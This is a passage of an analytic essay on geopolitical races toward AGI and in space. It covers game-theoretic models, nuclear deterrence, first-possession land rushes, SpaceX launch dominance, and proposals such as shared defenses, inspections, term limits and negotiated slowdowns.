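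c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it gains by cheating first. With the cost still at 10 and C, D and F at 3, 2 and 4, a country that cheats loses 19 and gains 3.6 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, so the agreement holds. At 50 percent it loses 11 and gains 10. At 60 percent it loses 10.7 and gains 11.6, so it is better off cheating. An agreement that is easy to keep while AGI seems distant can therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

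Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of arrival and leave a changing one to later work. If the chance rose over time, the outcome would probably be worse than these figures suggest. Two governments that expected the agreement to fail in its final years would have less reason to respect it earlier, because the threat of ending it would deter them less.

The gap between A and B represents any advantage of being first, so the model can describe racing to dominate without showing that domination is possible. If the loser could expect to be overpowered, B might be 0 instead of 40. The shared cost c needed to make going slowly stable would then rise from 18 to 30, so a cost of 20 would no longer be enough. If defenses would protect the loser as well, B would be closer to A and both countries could worry less about AI. The model leaves out territory that either country could take in the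 meantime, so it cannot represent racing for position.

Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications. A country might do better by arriving second and copying the winner, as some analysts expect China to do, which would give it less reason to hurry. The two countries may also disagree about how dangerous AGI is, whereas in the model they have the same information and the same opinion.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In his basic game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotage, whatever its rival does. He then adds weapons made possible by sudden AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.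 Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when he includes accumulating dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage should prevent both the race and the sabotage, whereas in Root's basic game both sides commit sabotage. The outcomes differ because Root's basic game is a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that holds back has no assurance that its rival will do the same.

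Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds can support cooperation, while Root found that they intensify competition. As in the earlier models of conflict, which effect occurs depends on whether a cheated party can still punish the cheater. Neither game can show whether this would be possible with AI, because the players' payoffs are assumptions.

### If nuclear weapons still protect their owners

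Fearon, whose theory of bargaining explained why rivals may fail to settle, doubts that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage over nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection that includes Mueller's essay, he argues that AGI would end mutual vulnerability only if it let a country destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defense. He thinks neither is likely unless AGI can also control people's minds.

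A surprise attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a country has 200 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker would destroy all of them only about 13 percent of the time. To be 90 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent per weapon, and it would need to know that its rate was that high. Fearon doubts that AGI could estimate this rate reliably without real tests. The defender can make the attack harder by using decoys and keeping its command systems disconnected from outside networks.

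A perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the targets. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices across the border, hide them on the seabed, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defenses.

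He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a contest between great powers. Contests between nuclear powers depend more on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept, so the side that cares more can prevail. Even a country that AGI had made enormously rich could not safely march on a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

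Fearon's strongest point is that the attacker can't test its plan. His argument is weaker on timing, because many of the countermeasures take years to build. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more promising against forces that had not adapted, and that the arms race to restore them would also be dangerous. He sets aside some capabilities, such as mass mind control, because no policy could protect against them. That is reasonable in a policy discussion, but it does not show that such capabilities are impossible.

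If he is right, racing to dominate makes little sense among countries with secure nuclear forces, since the winner could not overpower the others. A country without nuclear weapons or a committed ally would still have reason to fear the winner. Fearon mentions that AGI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that the first country to exploit AGI in battle might seize marginal territory.

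AGI would change the race for position too. Nuclear weapons already protect the core territory of the countries that own them, so AGI would create no new deadline for taking it. However, Fearon also guesses that AGI will favor defenders in conventional war once more than one country has it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and heavier fire. If both claims are right, the first country to use AGI well could take marginal territory, such as disputed islands and border regions, for a while, but later nobody could. The race argument would then apply to these places instead of whole countries.

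The nuclear auction would restrain this smaller race when a nuclear power cared enough about the territory. It would restrain the race much less when the land was claimed by a state without such a protector.

### Whether belief is enough

The expectation of a decisive advantage is enough to cause a race, and leaders might expect one even if Fearon is right. Mueller argues in the same collection that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts. Import AI, a newsletter that reviewed Burdette and Demelash's work, concluded that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It added that experts who explain to policymakers how much AI could change the world might help them prepare, but might also persuade them that they have to strike.

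Belief about the future may not be enough to start a war, though, because leaders also have to believe that their losses from attacking now would be low enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose Lowland is certain that Upland's AGI will leave it with only 9. If Lowland's losses in a war would be 5, attacking is worth 20 and it should fight. If Upland already has nuclear weapons and Lowland's losses would be 20, attacking is worth only 5 and Lowland should wait. So a government that is wrong about how AGI will later affect nuclear deterrence can still be deterred today.

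Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely for similar reasons. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, and a rumored AI breakthrough could make that fear worse.

A government needs much less conviction to take steps short of war. Even if it saw only a small chance that a rival would become dominant, it might sabotage the rival's data centers or spend heavily to get ahead, and either could confirm the rival's suspicions. Mistaken beliefs about dominance seem more likely to cause a race in AI development, with occasional sabotage, than a deliberate war between nuclear powers.

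Mazarr doubted that leaders held such beliefs when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one side complete mastery. Gradual progress would calm a government that feared sudden domination. It would do less to calm one racing to hold power before defenses mature, because slow, visible improvements in defenses would also give that government time to plan.

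## Racing to occupy what nobody owns yet

In every race described so far, somebody already held the prize, and the main restraint on challengers was the losses from fighting. Nobody lives on an asteroid, so a government or company that wants one only has to get there. If holding it afterward will be easy, the race argument applies without that restraint. Most of the evidence about races for things nobody owns concerns land.

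### Arriving too early

Under a rule of *first possession*, whoever first occupies something unowned becomes its owner. The economists Anderson and Hill (1990) argued in *The Race for Property Rights* that this rule makes people arrive too early. Frontier land often cost more to live on than it earned until a railroad or a market town came near. An owner with a secure title could wait until then to settle, but a claimant who waited would lose the land to someone else.

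Suppose a plot will yield one unit a year forever, starting in 1900. With the discount factor of 0.98 used earlier, it will be worth 50 in that year. Anyone living there before then loses 2 a year, so the best time to settle is 1900. But someone who arrives in 1899 still gains 47, and someone else can claim the plot first by arriving in 1898. Settlers have a reason to keep arriving earlier until 1880, when the losses before 1900 and the income after it are each worth about 33 on the day of arrival. The race uses up almost all of the plot's value even though nobody fights over it.

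The race is so long because ownership is secure. If owners faced a 20 percent chance of losing their land each year, the plot would be worth only 4.6 in 1900, and nobody would come more than a year early. The race is also less wasteful when one claimant has an advantage. If one settler loses only 1 a year while he waits, he can arrive in 1879, a year before anyone else would come, and still gain about 15.

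Anderson and Hill studied American homesteading. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers 160 acres if they lived on the land and improved it for five years, and it transferred about 270 million acres to private owners. Settlers could not outbid one another for free land, so they competed by settling sooner, and Anderson and Hill concluded that the rush used up much of the land's value. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, credit the economist Yoram Barzel with some of the first work on competition in time instead of price.

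The effects seem to have lasted. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* compares homesteaded land with land that the government sold for cash between 1862 and 1940. Homesteading has had a negative effect on land use today, and neither land quality nor differences among the settlers explain it. The paper's hypothesis is that early homesteaders got in the way of later development. Both groups had the same legal rights, including the right to sell, yet decades of trade did not undo the effects of the initial allocation.

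Rushes are not always so wasteful. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* finds that the rush to claim water in the American West may have wasted nothing, because nobody knew where the best sites were and later claimants learned from earlier ones. The most famous rushes may also have been smaller than people think. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (2020) uses land and census records to show that historical accounts greatly overstate how many settlers took part in those races for land, which began at a fixed time.

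The government may also have wanted people to come early. Allen and Leonard (2026) argue in *Why the Rush?* that homesteading established American control of specific areas without military force by moving millions of people into them. A government that wanted to hold part of the Moon could encourage private settlers for the same reason. The American land was not really unowned, however. *Original Assignment of Private Property* explains that colonists could treat it as free for the taking because Locke's theory placed its Native inhabitants in a state of nature. Asteroids have no inhabitants to displace, but people who reach space later would find the best places taken.

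### A permanent share of the stars

MacAskill's main example of a lasting freeze, in his Forethought essay on persistence, is the settlement of other star systems. Keeping power forever on Earth takes effort, but if star systems are very hard to conquer, the original division of them would last by default, whether or not the people who made it intended that.

He considers three ways of dividing them. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins will keep that power. An auction may let the richest bidders at that moment lock in their wealth. A principled rule might do better, but a mistake in the principle would be just as permanent.

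MacAskill thinks settling other star systems could become possible surprisingly soon after AI sets off a technological explosion. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival, as well as radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

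A small head start could decide who reaches a star first. If two rivals' ships both travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, the one that leaves a year later never catches up. Leaving early in a slower ship is less useful. A ship at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, so a rival at 99 percent could leave 98 years later and still arrive first.

Few people are patient enough to care, though. With an annual discount factor of 0.98, a star system that starts yielding returns in 101 years is worth 13 percent as much as one that starts today. One that starts in 1,010 years is worth about a billionth as much. The stars would mainly tempt people who cared about the very distant future or expected to live to see it, although the low cost might tempt others.

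### Growing instead of conquering

Resources inside the solar system would give an advantage much sooner. In his follow-up essay for Forethought, MacAskill warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to take them and gain permanent material superiority. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Whoever captured much of that energy could outgrow and dominate everyone else without using military force.

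Suppose two countries each have an industry in space that doubles in size every year, and one of them started three years earlier. Its industry will always be eight times as large. Growing a billionfold takes about 30 doublings, so after a few decades there will be no sunlight left to claim, and the leader will hold about 89 percent of it. With a ten-year lead, it would hold 99.9 percent. Countries that lag on Earth can often catch up by copying the leader, but here no sunlight would be left to use the copied technology on.

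The country that is behind can make this calculation too. It loses nothing when its rival's first solar collectors go up, but it can see that it will be helpless later and that the collectors are still few and fragile. Like Lowland when only Upland can build fortifications, it has a reason to attack early. A race for unowned resources may therefore start peacefully and still lead to a preventive war.

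### Who can get there

The country with the most rockets would have the best chance of taking these resources. In a November 2026 interview in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying.

That would be a big change even from SpaceX's current lead. According to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), the company carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81 percent of the world's total, and everyone else carried 537. If the others stayed at that level, SpaceX would have to carry about 53,000 tonnes a year to reach a 99 percent share of the cargo, which is more than 500 flights at 100 tonnes each. By mid-November 2026 it had carried 1,683 tonnes, putting it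 on course for less than in 2025. Capacity can grow faster than cargo, though, since a company can own rockets it has no reason to fly. The projection also assumes China does not soon build large reusable rockets of its own.

Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder" and lock rivals out of space. The interceptors planned for Golden Dome might make this possible, since an orbital weapon that could destroy a climbing missile could probably also destroy a rocket carrying satellites. According to the interview, rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, though rivals would have to decide whether to rely on that restraint before they could test it.

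Strikes on launch sites would work only while the leader still needed rockets from Earth. Forethought's list of first-mover advantages includes having machines make things from material already in space instead of launching them. Once factories on the Moon or asteroids could supply themselves, destroying a launch site would no longer stop their growth. The window in space would probably close around then, which could be long after one country came to dominate launches. The other advantages on the list, such as scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve designs by trial and error, would help the leader reach that point first.

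Another question in the interview is whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth if automation made industry grow explosively. A country that was ahead in rockets but expected to fall behind in factories and people would have a strong reason to use its rockets while they still gave it an advantage.

### Would the claims be easy to hold?

MacAskill's argument about the stars depends on star systems being defense-dominant, which he does not try to show. Distance would help a defender. An invading fleet would have to carry everything across light-years and slow down at the end, while the defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. Radio messages also travel faster than ships, so allies could send a settlement the design of a new weapon before a fleet armed with it arrived.

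But distance would also help an attacker who only wanted to destroy. A projectile launched from ten light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch. Each kilogram would hit with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear test. A settlement on a planet could not dodge it, although a settlement spread over thousands of separate habitats would be much harder to destroy. A distant settlement therefore looks hard to conquer but may not be hard to destroy, which is roughly the situation that nuclear weapons created on Earth. Threats would work less well than on Earth, because a demand would take ten years to arrive and the answer another ten to come back.

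A holder could also lose a settlement to revolt rather than attack. Britain lost thirteen American colonies this way, though they were only weeks away by ship. A government whose orders are ten years old when they arrive would have to trust the loyalty of its settlers, or of the AGI it sent. If they proved disloyal, the distribution of power might still become fixed, but in favor of the settlers.

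Claims inside the solar system would be harder to defend at first. Light travels between the planets in minutes or hours, and early installations would be few and dependent on supplies from Earth. The owner of such claims would be safe mainly because it had grown much larger than its rivals, so the danger there does not depend on defense being easier than attack.

### What the law forbids

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the treaty. Under it, a country cannot legally acquire territory in space by arriving first. Article IV also bans military bases and fortifications on celestial bodies.

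The treaty is less clear about extracting resources. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) distinguishes possessing a whole resource, such as a lake, from possessing a single flow from it, such as a bucket of its water. A 2015 American law draws a similar line, letting citizens own what they extract in space but making no claim to the body it comes from. A company that could sell every tonne it removed might use up an asteroid without ever owning it, and satellites can collect sunlight without claiming any territory. MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of extraction.

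A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. Still, uncertain ownership may discourage a rush. In the homestead example, a 20 percent yearly risk of losing the land led settlers to arrive one year early instead of twenty. The treaty could have a similar effect if claimants believed that other countries might someday enforce it against them. It would have little effect on a claimant who expected that no one could.

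### Agreeing on shares first

If countries agreed in advance on who would get what, nobody would need to arrive early to secure a share. But rivals would then have a reason to compete over the agreement, and what they competed for would depend on the rule for dividing shares. An auction would reward getting rich beforehand, which at least produces something useful. Equal shares for every person would lead to disputes about who counts as a person, and the answer could matter enormously if AI systems or digital copies of people qualified.

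Countries have already raced to claim positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the Earth. They register positions through the International Telecommunication Union, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. In the late 1980s Tonga applied for 16 positions and, after objections, kept a handful, some of which it leased. Operators began registering satellites they might never build. In 1988 the union's members reserved positions for every country for certain services. Competing for positions through paperwork wasted far less than launching satellites early would have.

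Larger resources would make bargaining harder. A country that expected to win 89 percent of the sunlight by racing would not accept half, so each side would have a reason to build rockets before the talks began, even if it never meant to use them to claim anything. Forethought similarly describes how launch dominance could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Any deal would also require the leader to keep its promise once it could safely break it.

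An agreement would be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will lead, because each side would have to consider how it would fare if it lost. SpaceX's share of launches suggests that this period is already ending. MacAskill says the relevant governments and companies are not seriously discussing such rules, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. That belief would also give them little reason to race.

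## What could make the window less dangerous

A challenger has reason to attack during the window if (p − x)V is greater than c. Anyone who wants a safer window can raise the challenger's share (x), lower its chance of winning (p), lower the value of a frozen position (V), or raise the losses from fighting (c). They can also reduce the first mover's advantage or change how long the window lasts. Most remedies improve one of these quantities but worsen another.

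### Sharing the defenses

If one party's defenses will mature first, the other party's chance of winning will soon collapse, and it may attack before that happens. Sharing the defenses would prevent the collapse. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, President Reagan offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, an immediate treaty at Reykjavik in October 1986 that would commit the United States to share the benefits of strategic defense, as long as both countries also eliminated their ballistic missiles.

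Gorbachev had suggested that the United States might strike first and use its shield to stop the retaliation, the danger the RAND missile-defense studies had measured. Reagan replied that neither side could do this if no ballistic missiles were left. Bombers and cruise missiles would remain, but he thought them too slow for a surprise attack. The shields would protect both countries against cheating and other countries' missiles.

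Gorbachev did not believe the United States would share. *Reagan's Parting Shot*, in the Los Angeles Times, relayed a newspaper account in which he said, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." According to the Nuclear Museum, he had found the offer unconvincing before Reykjavik.

He had good reason for doubt, because the Americans would have had to hand over the technology once it worked, when they would gain most by keeping it. With the payoffs from the secret fortifications example, Lowland should wait only if it thinks Upland is at least 69 percent likely to keep a promise to share.

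Rivals could develop the defenses together, so that each had the designs before either had a working shield. But each would then know a lot about how to get through the other's shield. Equal shields may not be safe either, since in Kent's example only one of two countries with equal shields could strike first and escape unharmed.

The Americans also offered to delay. Under their final proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, both countries would promise not to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years. That 1972 treaty limited missile defenses but allowed some research and testing. In an American record held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Gorbachev asks why he should endorse the American program now, when they could negotiate about it after the ten years. He wanted to confine the program to the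 laboratory, and the talks broke down.

A limit with an end date postpones the freeze, and everyone knows when to expect it. Reagan answered that neither side would have ballistic missiles by then. But if disarmament had stalled in the eighth year, a frightened Soviet Union would have had two years left to act.

Sharing has another drawback. Replacing a one-sided freeze with a two-sided one lets the frightened party relax, but it also makes every position more valuable to whoever holds it. A challenger with 30% of the prize and an even chance of winning the rest would still have reason to attack.

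### Verifying that nobody is seeking to dominate

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could make shared security practical. AI could design defenses, build them in enormous numbers, and support inspections that give a rival the information it needs without exposing other secrets. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he imagines two great powers that can each seek either defensive stability or domination. The table shows one country's payoffs.

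| This country seeks | Rival seeks stability | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 95 | −100 |
| Domination | 100 | Anywhere from −100 to 100 |

Drexler argues that governments overlook the outcome worth 95 to each because they assume defensive stability is technically impossible. He finds this odd, since many of the same people assume that superintelligent AI could do almost anything else. He expects that governments would choose stability if they were informed and had confidence in each other.

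His numbers are less encouraging than he suggests. If the uncertain outcome averages zero, a country does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, so the agreement depends on inspections. Suppose inspectors have a chance v of catching a bid for domination in time, after which both countries compete and average zero. Each country should then keep the agreement only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below

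(100v − 5)/95

If inspections catch half of all cheating, each side can tolerate a 47 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If they catch a fifth, the tolerance falls to 16 percent, and if they catch a twentieth, each side must be certain that its rival is complying. Drexler concedes that his figure for the value of winning omits pleasures such as crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. A government that valued domination at 200 would break an agreement even with a rival it trusted completely, unless inspections caught more than half of all cheating.

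Drexler proposes that a government that sees the benefits of stability should press its rival to accept them. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe, while a warning describes what will happen anyway. For example, one government could warn another that unlimited competition might destroy them both. But he observes that when nobody can predict what AI will do, arming for deterrence looks the same as arming for superiority. A government might therefore not see pressure from a heavily armed rival as an invitation to cooperate.

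Drexler expects governments to change course late. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he suggests that they keep competing for now while preparing detailed plans for a joint move to defenses. Once AI could build things quickly, they might carry out the move in years or even months. He also thinks the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading, because ordinary weapons could protect a country that had vastly more of them than any attacker. That protection would last only as long as inspections kept attackers from catching up.

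A quick move to defenses would leave less time to organize an attack, but a late one would come when cheating brings the greatest advantage. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, an agreement that holds while AGI is distant can fail as AGI gets closer. The Vietnam ceasefire of 1973 also warns that if two governments announced a rapid move to defenses before settling their territorial claims, their armies might rush to occupy disputed places.

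### Settling shares in advance

A settlement gives the challenger a large enough share that an attack would gain it too little to be worthwhile. A two-sided freeze then protects whatever the holder concedes. The parties would need to settle only the disputes over positions that somebody would fight for and that the defenses will soon make permanent. A settlement can still fail if a party holds out for better terms because it expects to be stronger next year, or if somebody outside the talks could also attack.

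Rivals inside a state can divide ministries, seats in parliament, regional governments and military commands, though they cannot split a presidency. Lebanon's leaders made a similar division in 1943, when they agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and that Christians would have six seats for every five held by Muslims. The ratio reflected a 1932 census. The Muslim share of the population grew, but the ratio stayed the same until 1989, fourteen years into a civil war. The outdated shares were one of the main grievances in that war, which also had several other causes, including the presence of armed Palestinian groups.

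Dividing offices may not be enough if one person controls the weapons. In the earlier example, a ruler's allies had reason to attempt a coup if they suspected him of building a loyal automated guard that would cut their share of power. If they controlled enough of the guard to be certain of keeping 40 percent of power, their suspicions would give them no reason for a coup. But if their part of the guard raised their chance of a successful coup above 60 percent, they would want to remove him even if he kept his promises.

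### Keeping positions open to revision

Power that must change hands on a certain date is worth less to someone who might seize it. In the example, an attack is worthwhile only if V is above 25. A ruler who has to leave after eight years has a V of about 7.5, and one who could stay for thirty years would still have a V below 23. Term limits could therefore remove the incentive to seize office even if nobody could oust the ruler by force before the term ended.

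The would-be ruler also has to believe that the limit will hold. If he expects to keep power forever should the limit fail, the eight-year limit deters him only if he thinks it is at least 59 percent likely to hold. He would not believe this based on the historical record, since about four in five illegal attempts by rulers to extend their power have succeeded. If he expected the same odds, V would be about 42. Someone who takes office by force is also unlikely to respect a rule about leaving it, so the limit has to depend on defenses he does not control.

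States could similarly agree to review a division of territory or resources every thirty years. The defenses would still stop anyone from taking more by force, and an arbitrator or a vote could correct shares that had become unfair, as Lebanon's had. However, a holder who expected to lose the next review would have thirty years to find a way to cancel it. Reviews also make concessions less attractive, since Lowland would accept four tenths of the prize if it could keep them, but would ask for more if it might have to give some back.

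Dividing control of the defenses lowers a plotter's chance of success. Suppose three institutions can give orders to a country's automated forces. A plotter has a 20 percent chance of winning over each one, and each has a 5 percent chance of being out of action during an attack. The table compares three rules for how many institutions must agree to an order.

| How many must agree | Chance the plotter gains control | Chance nobody can give orders in an attack |
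|---|---|---|
| Any one | 49% | 0.01% |
| Two | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Requiring two of the three looks like a good compromise, but the figures assume that the institutions fail independently. If all three relied on AI systems from one company, someone who had secretly made those systems loyal to them could win over all three at once. Getting two institutions to agree also takes time, so a foreign enemy would have more to gain from a surprise attack.

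### Protecting AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project may attack its data centers, power supply or researchers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage such attacks:

- *Protect and preempt* makes an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers p. The defender can hide or harden its sites, intercept attackers, and build spare capacity. It might also attack the rival's weapons first, at the risk of starting the war it wants to avoid.
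- *Threaten and respond* makes an attack more costly, which raises c. The threat usually has to go beyond the rival's own AI projects, because a country that is losing the race might gladly trade its projects for the leader's.
- *Reassure and reward* makes it more attractive to leave things alone. In the attack condition, this works like a larger share x. Governments could share technology, or open their projects enough to show that they do not plan to dominate anyone.

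Each approach has weaknesses. Protection is expensive, the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed. If an attack is cheap, even a tiny chance of success may justify it. Retaliation works poorly against hackers or saboteurs when nobody can prove who sent them. Reassurance depends on a reputation that changes slowly, and a rival will believe actions over words. Still, Mueller thinks reassurance matters, because desperate governments can start wars they will probably lose, as Japan did in 1941.

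The approaches can also conflict. Mueller points out that a country cannot make its AI projects as safe as possible while leaving them exposed in order to reassure its rivals. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the system of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, because it relies on AI projects being fairly easy to sabotage.

Hardening a site also gives a rival a deadline, as Iran did to Israel by building a plant inside a mountain. If Lowland expects it can sabotage Upland's AI project at any time, it can wait for evidence. If it learns that the site will be impregnable next year, it has to decide now, and in the earlier example a suspicion of about 6 percent was enough to justify sabotage with few drawbacks.

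Mueller does not discuss this difficulty. He says most protective measures barely threaten others because they provide little offensive power. That is true of the walls, but a rival may fear what is being built behind them. Upland could reduce the problem by hardening its sites before they contained anything worth attacking. It could also spread its work gradually over many places, so that no single completion date became a deadline. Building everything in secret would hide the deadline but make Lowland more suspicious.

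### Making second place survivable

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI however it happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They worry that governments will race recklessly if they believe the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

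Better defenses could help by making it less bad to finish second. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, when second place was worth 40, a country gained 18 by accelerating alone, which outweighed a shared loss of 10. Raising that value to 70 would reduce the gain to 9, less than the shared loss, so a slow race would be stable if each country trusted the other.

Mazarr makes a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It adds formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programs. It also calls for better intelligence about AI progress and continued investment so that neither country falls far behind. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he relies mainly on each side's ability to withstand an attack and retaliate, as in the Cold War.

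Both proposals depend on defenses keeping up with AI. If AGI gave attackers a large enough lead, no amount of preparation would make second place tolerable, and governments would be right to fear it. The proposals would also do little to discourage racing for position. As a country became better at withstanding attacks, it would move closer to a freeze, and its rivals might hurry to settle old claims by force before then.

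Leaders also have to believe that their country could survive coming second. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Their beliefs about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that could make a crisis less stable. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating the military power of AGI, though he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

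### Whether a faster passage is safer

In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals can do. Satellites can count missile silos, but AI progress depends on code, data and private computers, so governments may assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises.

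A shorter window would leave fewer years for such mistakes. Kreps also expects AGI to make governments better at predicting how a rival will interpret a blockade or a sanction. She does not recommend a secret sprint. Her argument assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the systems' details stay private.

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks competition makes people careless. Companies once held back some models for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Cold War stability took years to build, and the two superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them they needed one. If AI could change the balance of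 power in weeks, leaders might think they had to strike before any such arrangements existed. Automated forces could also turn a small clash into a war before anyone understood what was happening.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A passage that Kreps calls fast could therefore be slower than the one that alarms Brundage.

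They also disagree about how much racing raises the yearly risk of a major war. If that risk is 2 percent, the total risk is about 26 percent over fifteen years and less than 10 percent over five. Kreps is right to want a shorter window if the yearly risk stays about the same. But if racing raises it above 5.9 percent, a five-year window is more dangerous than a fifteen-year window at 2 percent.

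Faster progress on defenses makes war more likely when they will protect only one party. In the earlier example of one-sided fortifications, Upland and Lowland could settle if Upland's advantage took ten years to develop, but not if it took nine. Faster progress is safer when defenses will protect everyone and the parties have already settled their claims, because a challenger that needed three years to prepare an attack could not finish within a two-year window.

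The collection's editors think the dispute depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure, and on whether that pressure makes governments and companies less open. Both can be observed. If companies spend less time testing their systems and publish less about them as the race tightens, the yearly risk is probably rising and Kreps's assumption about transparency is failing. Kreps admits that an open country could be at a disadvantage against a secretive one. Unless governments agree on inspections before they accelerate, Brundage has the better argument.

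The time needed to set up inspections may also limit how short the window can safely be. Brundage thinks inspectors could track advanced chips and account for how their owners use them, leaving little "dark compute" whose purpose nobody knows. But past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. AI might speed up the research, though it's less clear that governments would trust the results any sooner.

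### Slowing down and talking

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. A joint slowdown would make the window less likely to close in any given year, so a challenger whose chance of winning was rising would have more reason to wait. Waiting helps only if the parties use the extra time to settle their claims or agree on inspections, because otherwise the slowdown adds more dangerous years.

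A slowdown by one country could be worse than none, because its rival might get strong defenses first. An agreement to slow down until a fixed date would have the same problem as the ten-year promise at Reykjavik, since anyone who expected to be worse off afterward would know how long they had to act.

Mueller recommended talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks, partly to make both more content with the status quo. In September 2026, the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue. Talks could matter even without a treaty. In the example of secret fortifications, talks that lowered Lowland's suspicion from 35 percent to 25 percent would prevent a war.

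Brundage suggests visits to each other's laboratories, joint safety research and advance notice of major new AI systems. Advance notice would make a sudden breakthrough less alarming, but a frightened government would also learn how much time it had left to act. It would be safer if the government making the announcement also offered its rival a defense against the new system.
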